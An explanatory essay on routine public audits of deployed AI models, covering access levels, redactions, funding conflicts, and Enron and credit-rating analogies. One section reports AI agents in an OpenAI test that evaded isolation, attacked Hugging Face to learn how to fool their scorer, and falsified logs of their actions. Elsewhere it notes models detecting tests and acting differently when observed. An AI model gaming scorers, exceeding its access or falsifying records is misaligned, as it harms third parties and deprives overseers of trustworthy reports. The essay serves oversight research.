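# Routine public audits of deployed AI models: who could pay for them, who could run them, and what legal protection they need

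## What an outside audit of a deployed AI model is

In an outside audit of an AI model, a body independent of the model's developer examines the model, or the developer itself, against stated criteria. Such audits are ordinary in other industries, where accountants audit the books of listed companies and independent laboratories test consumer products. Hundreds of millions of people now use the general-purpose models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but the companies that sell these models do most of the testing. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) judge that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that test AI models or certify products, so those authors have some stake in its conclusions.

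State laws and company pledges have begun to call for outside audits, but people mean very different things by "audit". The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) applies the term "third-party AI assessment" to proposals for audits of particular uses, for private bodies that certify models, for a government office that approves systems before release, and for outsiders stationed inside AI companies.

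### Evaluation, red teaming and audit

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much ibuprofen to give a feverish four-year-old, and the developer has stated publicly that the chatbot never recommends more than the dose on the label. An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, a tester asks the chatbot a thousand dosing questions and counts the answers that exceed the label dose. Red teaming is an attempt to make the model fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses. The tester might pose as a hurried nurse, or give the child's weight in pounds and call it kilograms, and keep trying until the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose.

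An auditor may use both techniques, but starts from the developer's claim and ends with a reasoned conclusion about it. Besides testing the model, the auditor would want to know how the developer checked the claim, whether the tested version is the one parents use, and what the company did when a pharmacist complained. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a "systematic, evidence-based process" in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. Its purpose is to give assurance that the organisation's statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards.

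Two November 2026 publications from METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable ("frontier") models, show the difference between an evaluation and an audit. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is an evaluation, which measured public models' abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is closer to an audit, because it checked a developer's specific claim that its models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, with the help of non-public data. METR agreed that the risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

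An audit therefore needs something definite to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that there is enough to check, arguing that companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. The objection is strong for that kind of risk but much weaker for the ibuprofen claim, because the label gives a number.

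### Who counts as an outsider

The paper *FLARE-AI* (2026) sorts testing by how independent the tester is of the developer. In first-party assessment, the developer's own staff check the ibuprofen answers. In second-party assessment, a contractor checks them for the developer. In third-party assessment, someone independent checks them, such as a children's hospital that decides to run the test itself. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) similarly separates outsiders whom the developer selects or pays from public bodies, publicly appointed auditors, academics and civil society.

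For Brundage and colleagues, by contrast, an outside firm paid by the developer can count as a third party, provided that its lead auditors hold no shares in the developer, its fee does not depend on the result, and it does not rely too heavily on one client. Both sides want the auditor to be independent, but they disagree about whether an auditor paid by the developer can be. Auditors in other industries have long faced the same conflict of interest.

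Only a few organisations now get more access than an ordinary customer. They include METR and Apollo Research, which studies deception and sabotage by models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested models before release. Commercial firms are starting to do this work too. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that Anthropic has engaged Accenture, a consultancy, to evaluate and red-team its models, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years.

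### Why test a model that is already in use

Testing a model before release lets the developer fix faults before the public encounters them. According to Brundage and colleagues, the British and American institutes have found problems that developers then fixed in time. OpenAI's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) describe the usual arrangement, in which outside testers received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates.

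A deployed model is one already available to users or customers. It differs somewhat from the model before release because it comes with standing instructions, filters, search tools and memory, and the developer can change any of these without changing the model itself. Suppose the chatbot passes its dosing test in March and gains web search in May. It may now repeat a dose from a parenting forum, and the March result no longer describes it. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift and note that companies often update their systems without giving outsiders a chance to look again.

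Another reason to test under ordinary conditions is that models may answer more cautiously when the user appears to be an auditor. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) reports an experiment in which researchers at the nonprofit lab Transluce kept the tasks the same and varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models answered more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI company.

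Deployed models are only part of the risk. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst loss-of-control risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the whole company. An audit limited to the public product can serve its users well and still miss a dangerous model that the company hasn't released.

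### What "routine" and "publishable" add

A routine audit runs on a fixed schedule and is repeated as the model changes. Brundage and colleagues suggest auditing different parts of a company at different intervals. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so a deep review once or twice a year may be enough. A new release or a serious incident should trigger a new review, and automated monitoring should cover behaviour that can change within days. Auditors should state the conditions each finding depends on, and the finding should lapse when those conditions no longer hold.

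The closest example so far of a regular audit cycle is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents used internally at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, independent of any product launch, and tentatively planned a second round for late 2026. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR calls this approach much more promising for misalignment risks than the usual assessment of one model at its release.

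An audit is publishable if the developer cannot veto its findings. The developer may correct factual errors and keep trade secrets, or details useful to an attacker, out of the public version. Plenty of serious outside testing does not meet this condition. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a proprietary Google model, by Miles Brundage's AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the results, so Google could not shape them. AVERI then reported to Google in confidence, and the public never saw a safety score.

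The four companies in METR's spring exercise had no right to approve the public report. This was an improvement on earlier arrangements, which required METR to submit some reports for approval. The companies could still redact non-public information about themselves, or drop out without anyone hearing of it. METR acknowledges that, because it depends on good relations with the companies, it was slow to contest redactions and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor central.

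Even without a veto, a developer can leave readers with little evidence to check. METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose this redaction, so readers at least know how much is missing. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a developer which reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company could not redact a finding merely for being unfavourable.

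Publication also does not oblige a developer to act. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) examined 179 findings of significant risk from outside evaluations and found no specific, proportionate and publicly documented company response to 154 of them, or 86%. Some companies may have acted without saying so, but readers of the published evaluations cannot tell whether they did.

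### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how far others can rely on an audit. The lower levels are meant to catch a developer's mistakes, and the upper ones to catch deliberate deception as well. The costs below are their rough estimates, and the last column gives their view in January 2026.

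| Level | Duration | What the auditors get | Cost | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Achievable, with early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view of the system's internals; samples of training logs; safety documents; interviews across the company | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
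| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of that, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections of facilities | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

For the ibuprofen claim, an AAL-1 auditor could report that three weeks of testing found no overdose, but would take the developer's word that the tested version is the one on parents' phones. An AAL-2 auditor would check that and rerun a sample of the developer's tests. This could expose sloppiness or cherry-picked results, but not a long and careful concealment. At AAL-3, auditors would watch major decisions as the company makes them. AAL-4 is for a developer with ample resources and a strong motive to cheat. Its methods, some borrowed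 from arms control, include using several independent teams, rewarding whistleblowers, and destroying sample chips to look for tampering.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They place the best existing work no higher than AAL-1, based on their survey of practice up to December 2025. Most outside evaluators could only send questions to a model and read the answers, as any user can. They worked under confidential, individually negotiated contracts, produced one-off assessments, and rarely examined how the company made its decisions. A few engagements qualified for AAL-1, including METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk. Even these relied heavily on the company's own statements, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other fields would not call such work an audit.

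Outside evaluators have since gained deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported in October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, although *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. By access alone, METR's work at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1. But AAL-2 also depends on standard methods, and Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Without such standards, a claim to have reached AAL-2 will be hard to test.

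AAL-3 and AAL-4 depend on tools that are not ready. One is compute accounting, which tracks how a developer's chips are used so that no large training run goes unnoticed. Another is the secure enclave, a sealed computing environment in which auditor and developer can run a test without seeing each other's secrets. When Brundage and colleagues wrote, trials of enclaves with Anthropic and the UK institute had covered only small systems outside production. AVERI's test of the Gemini model has since applied the method to a commercial product, but running a set of prompts is much simpler than monitoring a whole company. AAL-3 also requires that the money come from someone other than the audited company, and that an oversight body receive the unredacted reports and be able to inspect the audit itself.

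### Five questions to ask of any arrangement

Those last conditions have nothing to do with computing, and they matter for modest audits as well. Five questions bring them out.

1. Who chooses the auditor? A developer that makes its own choice can shop for a lenient one. A regulator could assign the auditor instead, or a lottery could.

2. Who pays? A fee that does not depend on the result still leaves the auditor hoping for the next contract. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress towards other payment models by the end of 2026; in September Anthropic could still write that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

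3. Who grants access? For anything beyond the public product, the developer usually does, and what it grants voluntarily it can withdraw. A law could take that choice away.

4. Who decides on publication? The power is often split. In METR's work at Anthropic, the evaluator controlled the conclusions and the company controlled much of the evidence.

5. Who penalises a bad audit? In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises the auditors of listed companies; Congress created it after the accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar body for AI, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Without one, a careless auditor risks mainly its reputation, while a strict one may lose its access.

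## How a recurring audit goes from access to published report

A recurring audit goes through the same steps each time. After something triggers it, the auditor and the developer agree on its scope and the access it needs. The auditor runs the tests and drafts a report, which the developer checks for factual errors and secrets. After publication, people can rely on the findings until the model or the company changes too much, and then the auditor starts again.

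### Trigger and scope

A scheduled date, a new release or an incident can start an audit. METR did work of each kind in 2026. It reviewed Anthropic's February and August risk reports, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before their release, and investigated a serious incident at OpenAI.

Routine audits are hard to base on incidents, because the company usually learns of them first and can keep quiet. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log their AI agents' misbehaviour systematically and to open the worst cases to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers. Audits on a fixed schedule depend less on anyone's willingness to disclose problems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), from the AI policy research centre GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

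The value of a clean result depends on the audit's scope. An audit of the ibuprofen claim might cover only questions in English about children over two, and a parent who reads the headline wouldn't know that. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes basing the scope on the developer's own safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or falsify. That limits the work, but a company could submit only the claims it expects evaluators to verify. Brundage and colleagues would therefore let auditors define their own criteria and adjust the scope if they find something unexpected.

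### What each kind of access can support

| Access | What the auditor can do in the ibuprofen case | Conclusion it supports | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Ask dosing questions as a parent would | The chatbot gave these answers in that week | Why it gave them, and what it does with other questions |
| Interface without safety filters | Put the same questions to the bare model | How far the good result depends on the filters | Whether the model behaved normally during the test |
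| Model internals | Read the model's reasoning and internal activity | Whether the model seemed to recognise the test | Whether the company uses the model as it claims |
| Documents and staff | Compare test logs, complaints and release decisions, and interview employees | Whether the company's account of its own checks is accurate | Anything the company keeps out of its records |

Suppose an auditor asks a model a thousand dosing questions through its public interface, and no answer recommends an overdose. By a standard rule of thumb, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate of overdose recommendations is below about three in a thousand. If parents asked 100,000 such questions a day, that could still mean up to 300 overdose recommendations daily. The estimate also applies only to questions like the ones in the test. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and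 cannot do* (2024) similarly argues that a test gives a lower bound on a model's dangerous abilities, because people outside the test may find approaches the testers never tried.

An auditor who can test a model without its filters can tell whether a safe result comes from the model or the filters. If the unfiltered model recommends overdoses and a filter catches them, the developer's safety claim depends on the filter, and the auditor should concentrate on getting past it.

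A model's answers alone can also mislead an auditor. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, warns that frontier models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. An auditor who can read a model's reasoning has some chance of noticing when this happens. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary, companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give qualified outside evaluators this deeper access, including to a model's internal activity, its reasoning and the version with the fewest safety measures. The code makes exceptions for a model that the company has shown to be comparably safe to an earlier one, and for a company that can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts.

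Auditors most need access to documents and staff when the danger comes from how a company builds and uses its models. Apollo Research argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the incident that METR investigated at OpenAI, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents undergoing an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what three outside researchers learned about the agents' conduct. Two were from METR and one was from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit.

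The investigation covered seven questions and a period that OpenAI set, from 26 June to 13 July. That scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000.

OpenAI initially planned a two-day visit to its premises in late July. It gave the researchers about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That sample could show what the attackers did, but not how many agents took part or what the others were doing. The researchers raised questions about the data, and OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August and two more in the middle of the month. On the last visit, it supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simpler search for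 any agent that had used a particular message board. The team also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. It could not query the internal model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident.

METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks they could not complete by the permitted method and were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers, even though they recognised that this was outside their assigned tasks. Agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all small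 in scale as far as METR could tell.

That last finding affects the quality of the evidence because the investigators relied on those same records. They thought it unlikely that agents had altered the message board in any important way, but couldn't rule it out. They also had far more text than three people could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that the team missed for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. METR judged that an investigation without AI help would have been completely infeasible in the time available.

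Outside testers sometimes get more than six days. METR lists two other engagements in 2026 in which outsiders had three weeks to attack the systems a company uses to monitor its AI agents. A METR employee did this at Anthropic in the spring, and one employee each from METR and Redwood did it at OpenAI in the autumn. Both found new vulnerabilities.

### The developer's comments and redactions

Once the auditor has a draft, the developer may correct factual errors but is not supposed to influence the conclusions, though the two are hard to separate in practice. After OpenAI commented on METR's draft, METR corrected errors but also edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. METR stands by its substantive conclusions, but acknowledges that while drafting and negotiating redactions, it knew it might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate the next incident. An auditor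 could publish the developer's comments with its own replies so that readers can judge the developer's influence.

OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the engagement. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also withheld some figures and some context about how it had trained and used the internal model. METR states at the start of the public version that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. Readers can't check this themselves, but METR has seen the redacted material.

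METR published its report 28 days after its first visit. OpenAI issued a separate account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which drew on the work of METR and of outside advisers including the security company CrowdStrike. METR did not see that account before publication or set out to confirm its claims, so METR's investigation is not an audit of it.

Earlier reviews show some of what else companies hold back. Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions from its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report to OpenAI. Sato said none of them affected the conclusions or the tone. But such a checklist can matter a good deal. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, it asked the company to confirm certain assumptions it expected its assessment to depend on.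 METR could not publish the answers, so readers can't examine them.

One remedy is for the auditor to review the redactions too. METR (2026) did so for Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic supplied the unredacted text, and METR assessed how much the company had removed and whether METR agreed with the stated reasons. METR also reviewed the report itself. It thought Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, but it faulted the reasoning in several places and saw a risk that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed problems because the model could detect that it was being tested.

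METR was blunter in May 2026 about another Anthropic report, which argued that the risk of catastrophe from AI-automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. The review did not find that the risk was high, but its conclusion was still one no company would want, and METR was able to publish it even though Anthropic had granted access voluntarily.

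Brundage and colleagues recommend giving the public a summary or a redacted report. The company's board and executives, and in some cases a regulator, would get the full report because they have a right to know more.

### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic set out its approach to outside evaluators in October 2026, after signing a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. It wants evaluators who have expertise in frontier models and hold no shares in the company they evaluate. It is working with METR, Accenture and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The six METR staff with employee-like access also have company equipment and workspace, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic has no veto over their conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*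 (Boero, 2026). It can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026), the law professor Evelyn Aswad questions whether this approach will create meaningful oversight. Each of the five questions that apply to any audit gives reason for doubt. Anthropic chooses its evaluators and can refuse one. In September it declined to submit its latest model for testing by a leading British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Because the arrangement is voluntary, Anthropic could also decline to submit a model to METR.

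Anthropic pays Accenture, whereas METR's standard policy is to take no fee for such assessments, so money is less of a problem with METR. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic concedes that pooled or government funding would be better.

The right to publish is the strongest part of the terms, but it protects METR's conclusions better than its evidence because Anthropic can still require redactions. No outside body is responsible for penalising METR for careless work or Anthropic for quietly narrowing METR's access.

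More than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations have signed a stricter list drawn up by evaluators, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to keep full editorial control, take no payment that depends on their findings, and have no other significant business with the company. They also want each company to host several evaluators, who should be free to publish their disagreements with one another and with the company's staff. METR seems to satisfy the conditions on money. Accenture earns part of its revenue by helping businesses deploy AI, so whether it qualifies depends on how much of that work it does with Anthropic.

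### OpenAI's terms

In September 2026, OpenAI published four areas it wants outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one principle gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. The accompanying protocol covers changes of scope, disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and delays before publication.

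NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers share Mowshowitz's disappointment with the access on offer, though Mowshowitz finds it plausible that OpenAI has met the looser White House accord. Anthropic's access terms, then, are more generous. OpenAI's rules on disputes and cooling-off periods address independence instead. However much access evaluators have, they aren't fully independent if they hope for a job at the company or can't contest a refusal.

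Giving the developer time to fix a problem before publication makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it is harder to justify for the ibuprofen fault, because parents keep getting bad advice in the meantime. Also, if the developer fixes the fault first, the published finding describes a chatbot that no longer exists, and the auditor has to test again before saying anything about the new one.

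### When a finding expires

A silent update causes the same difficulty, but no one outside the company knows about it. The published report looks as valid as before, and parents cannot tell that the chatbot has changed since the auditor tested it.

Dating a review helps readers tell which version it covers. METR tied its first review of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 sabotage report to the text of 11 February, published a second version dated 3 March, and promised an update if further changes materially affected its opinion. METR could compare versions of the report, but a date is not enough for an audit of a chatbot, which its developer can alter without leaving outsiders anything to compare.

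Expiry conditions like those Brundage and colleagues recommend would help only if the auditor learned of changes that triggered them. The ibuprofen report might state that its result applies to a named model version with web search switched off. The developer would have to tell the auditor about every relevant change, and the auditor would need a way to detect any the developer didn't report.

Automated monitoring could do part of this. Suppose the auditor puts 200 new dosing questions to the chatbot every night. If an update raised the share of answers recommending an overdose from zero to 1%, that night's questions would have about an 87% chance of exposing at least one. If the share rose to only 0.1%, the chance would be 18% on the first night but 94% over two weeks. One such answer would be enough to suspend the finding and trigger a closer look, though it would not prove that the developer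 had changed anything.

Auditors have to keep changing the questions, because a developer that sees the same ones every night could tune its model to answer them well. MINT Research reports that MLCommons, the consortium behind the AILuminate safety benchmark, keeps reserve sets of prompts to rotate. AVERI went further in its test of a Google model and hid the prompts from Google altogether.

An auditor would need continuing access to staff and records to learn that the company had disbanded the team that reads pharmacists' complaints. Nightly questions would not reveal the change, so an auditor without that access would have to wait for the next full review. Full reviews are still slow. METR published its assessment of the risk from Anthropic's mid-July models on 5 November, six weeks after it published its evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

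## Audits paid for by the developer

The simplest way to get an outside audit is for the developer to buy one. Listed companies buy their annual audits, and Anthropic now has a similar arrangement with Accenture. The developer picks a firm and negotiates the scope and the fee. When the contract ends, the developer decides whether to hire the same firm again.

Each of those decisions gives the developer some influence over the result. In the ibuprofen case, the developer could choose a firm known for lenient reports, limit the test to questions in English, and offer a fee that covers one week of work instead of three, all without anyone lying. The developer also grants the auditor access, and their contract determines what the auditor may publish. No AI oversight body is yet responsible for penalising bad audits.

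The auditor's duty is to people who aren't paying for the audit. *Accounting's Big Lie*, by the US watchdog group POGO, quotes the Supreme Court's view that an accountant's "public watchdog" role demands total independence from the client. Stein and colleagues argue that auditors want to be chosen again, which gives those chosen by the audited company a reason to be lenient and those appointed by a public body a reason to do good work. These are idealised types, and Stein and colleagues point out that many publicly appointed auditors have conflicts too, often because they also sell consulting.

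### When a lenient report pays

Suppose the auditor finds that the chatbot does recommend overdoses, and the developer would prefer a report that plays this down. In purely financial terms, a lenient report pays when

*d × V > q × P*

Here *d* is how much a harsh report raises the chance of losing the client, and *V* is the profit the auditor expects from that client in future. The chance that someone exposes a false report is *q*, and *P* is what exposure would cost the auditor in fines, lawsuits and lost business.

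In an invented example, the auditor makes a profit of $600,000 a year from the developer and hopes to keep the work for five more years, so *V* is $3 million. A harsh report raises the chance of losing the client from 10% to 50%, so *d* is 40%. Exposure would cost $10 million but is only 5% likely. The table shows this case and three variations.

| Invented case | Expected loss from a harsh report | Expected penalty for a false one | Which report pays |
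|---|---|---|---|
| As described | $1.2 million | $0.5 million | Lenient |
| The auditor also makes $2 million a year from consulting for the developer | $5.2 million | $0.5 million | Lenient |
| A second auditor rechecks the work, so exposure is 20% likely | $1.2 million | $2 million | Honest |
| Someone else appoints the auditor, and the developer cannot dismiss it | Nothing | $0.5 million | Honest |

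Without consulting income, the honest report would be more profitable if the chance of exposure rose above 12% or the cost of exposure rose above $24 million. Consulting income would raise the 12% threshold to 52%.

Many auditors would report the overdoses anyway, so the inequality measures the pressure on them and doesn't predict what they will do. But Brundage and colleagues warn that bias towards the client can be unconscious as well as conscious, and even an honest auditor who hopes for another contract may come to believe that a borderline answer is acceptable. Waiving the fee, as METR does, doesn't remove all the pressure, because METR could still lose access to a company's next model.

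### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen, then one of the five biggest accounting firms, audited Enron, a Texas energy company that used partnerships to keep debts and losses off its books. Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran some of these partnerships. In February 2001, Andersen's staff met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. According to internal documents that congressional investigators later obtained (Fox News, 2015), they discussed Fastow's conflict of interest and how much he was earning from the partnerships. They estimated that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, judged that they could manage the risks, and kept the client. In August, the whistleblower Sherron Watkins told Andersen she had serious concerns about the off-the-books deals. Enron went bankrupt that December.

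So Andersen had, in effect, worked through the inequality. On one side was the $100 million a year that Enron might pay. A rough guide to the other side is the fine Andersen received in 2001 over its audits of another client, Waste Management. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, fined it $7 million, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Investors can also sue over a failed audit, which adds to the cost, but the fine was small compared with a year of Enron's possible fees.

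Andersen also sold Enron advice on the partnerships for $5.7 million, according to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002). The article covers a report by a committee of Enron's board, which concluded that Andersen had not fulfilled its professional responsibilities. Andersen replied that Enron's leaders were trying to shift the blame. They had a motive to do so, but Andersen's own record of the February meeting shows that the firm knew about Fastow's conflict of interest.

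In 2000, the SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, proposed to stop accounting firms from auditing and advising the same client. Members of Congress threatened the SEC's funding, and the proposed ban failed, as Cray recounts in *Who Killed the SEC's "Double-Dipping" Rule?*

A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002, and the firm gave up its licences to practise. The Supreme Court later overturned the verdict, but the business never recovered, according to The Washington Times. A penalty of that size would have outweighed any client's fees if Andersen had thought it likely, so even very large penalties may not deter an auditor who expects to get away with it. They also fall on the whole firm, which in Andersen's case included thousands of people who had never worked on Enron, whereas the partners in charge of a big client have the most to gain from keeping it.

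Congress responded by barring auditors from most consulting for the companies they audit and creating a body to oversee auditors. Quartz reports that fewer companies now publish inaccurate accounts, partly because of the new rules. Companies still pay their own auditors, so this is some evidence that the arrangement can work better with outside oversight. The rules were introduced together, so it's hard to say how much each contributed.

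### Credit ratings before and after 2008

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. They once earned their income mainly from investors who subscribed to the ratings, but they moved towards charging bond issuers, who want high ratings. An issuer of mortgage-backed securities could ask several agencies what rating they were likely to give and hire the most generous. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their top ratings to many securities that later collapsed.

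*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, blames the failure on lax oversight. The law had shielded the agencies from liability for their errors, and Hadfield and Clark say the government did not formally supervise them. That was true for most of the boom, since Congress gave the SEC authority to register and examine the agencies only in 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024), after they had already rated many of the bad securities.

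The 2006 law was also meant to increase competition. Ten agencies are now registered, but the three largest, S&P, Moody's and Fitch, still earn 91% of the revenue. More competitors wouldn't necessarily have made ratings stricter, because as long as issuers choose the agency, each new one gives them another place to look for a generous rating.

After the 2008 financial crisis, Senator Al Franken proposed that someone other than the issuer should choose the credit rating agency. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the SEC to study the idea and then adopt it by rule, as far as the SEC judged this necessary or appropriate. In its 2011 *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings*, the SEC asked whether a public or private utility, or the industry's own regulatory body, could assign agencies to rate complex securities such as those backed by mortgages.

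The study was due in July 2012, two years after the Act, and came out that December. According to the law firm Orrick, it considered three options: assigning the agencies, changing an existing rule about sharing data, and finding other ways to pay for ratings. It recommended a roundtable discussion as the next step. Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) reported that the SEC's staff wanted more research before any decision. The SEC never adopted the assignment system. The Act set a deadline for the study but left the rule to the SEC's judgement, so opponents hadn't needed to win the argument. A legislature that wants someone else to assign AI auditors should probably name the body that will do it and the date it must start.

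The rule about sharing data is a more modest remedy. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Notes Progress, Room for Improvement at Credit Rating Agencies* (2013) explains that issuers give the agency they hire information that rival agencies can't see. Since 2009, an agency may not publish an issuer-paid rating of a complex security unless the other registered agencies can get certain information about the deal. Any of them can then offer a second opinion. A similar rule could require an AI developer to offer a second auditor the evidence it gave the first. This would raise the chance of exposing a lenient report, but developers would resist showing model internals to more outsiders.

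### Few auditors and few clients

AI auditing has the same conflict of interest in a much smaller market. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that organisations testing the safety of frontier models had only a few hundred full-time staff in total. They estimated that METR had 21 to 50 people and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. Tech Policy Press warns that small assessors are especially likely to become dependent on the companies they assess.

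In other industries, a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees is often treated as a warning sign. An auditor would need at least seven equal-paying clients to keep each below 15%, and METR's spring exercise covered only four companies. Fortune (2026) reports that AVERI was trying to raise $13 million for 14 staff and two years of operations, or $6.5 million a year. For an organisation of that size, a single AAL-2 audit at $1 million would be about 15% of the annual budget. Brundage and colleagues accept that frontier AI may need a higher threshold, but add that auditors could stay below the usual one by taking on other kinds of client.

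Share ownership can also create conflicts of interest. Many of the people best able to audit a frontier developer used to work for one and still own part of it. Excluding them could leave too few auditors, and many developers are private companies, whose former employees can't easily sell their shares at short notice. Brundage and colleagues would therefore apply their ban on shares only to lead auditors and let other team members keep theirs if they disclose them. They recognise that a lead auditor could become a front for a subcontractor who has a conflict of interest and does the real work. Charitable funding doesn't completely avoid the problem, since AVERI's donors include current and former employees of frontier developers, although none are executives.

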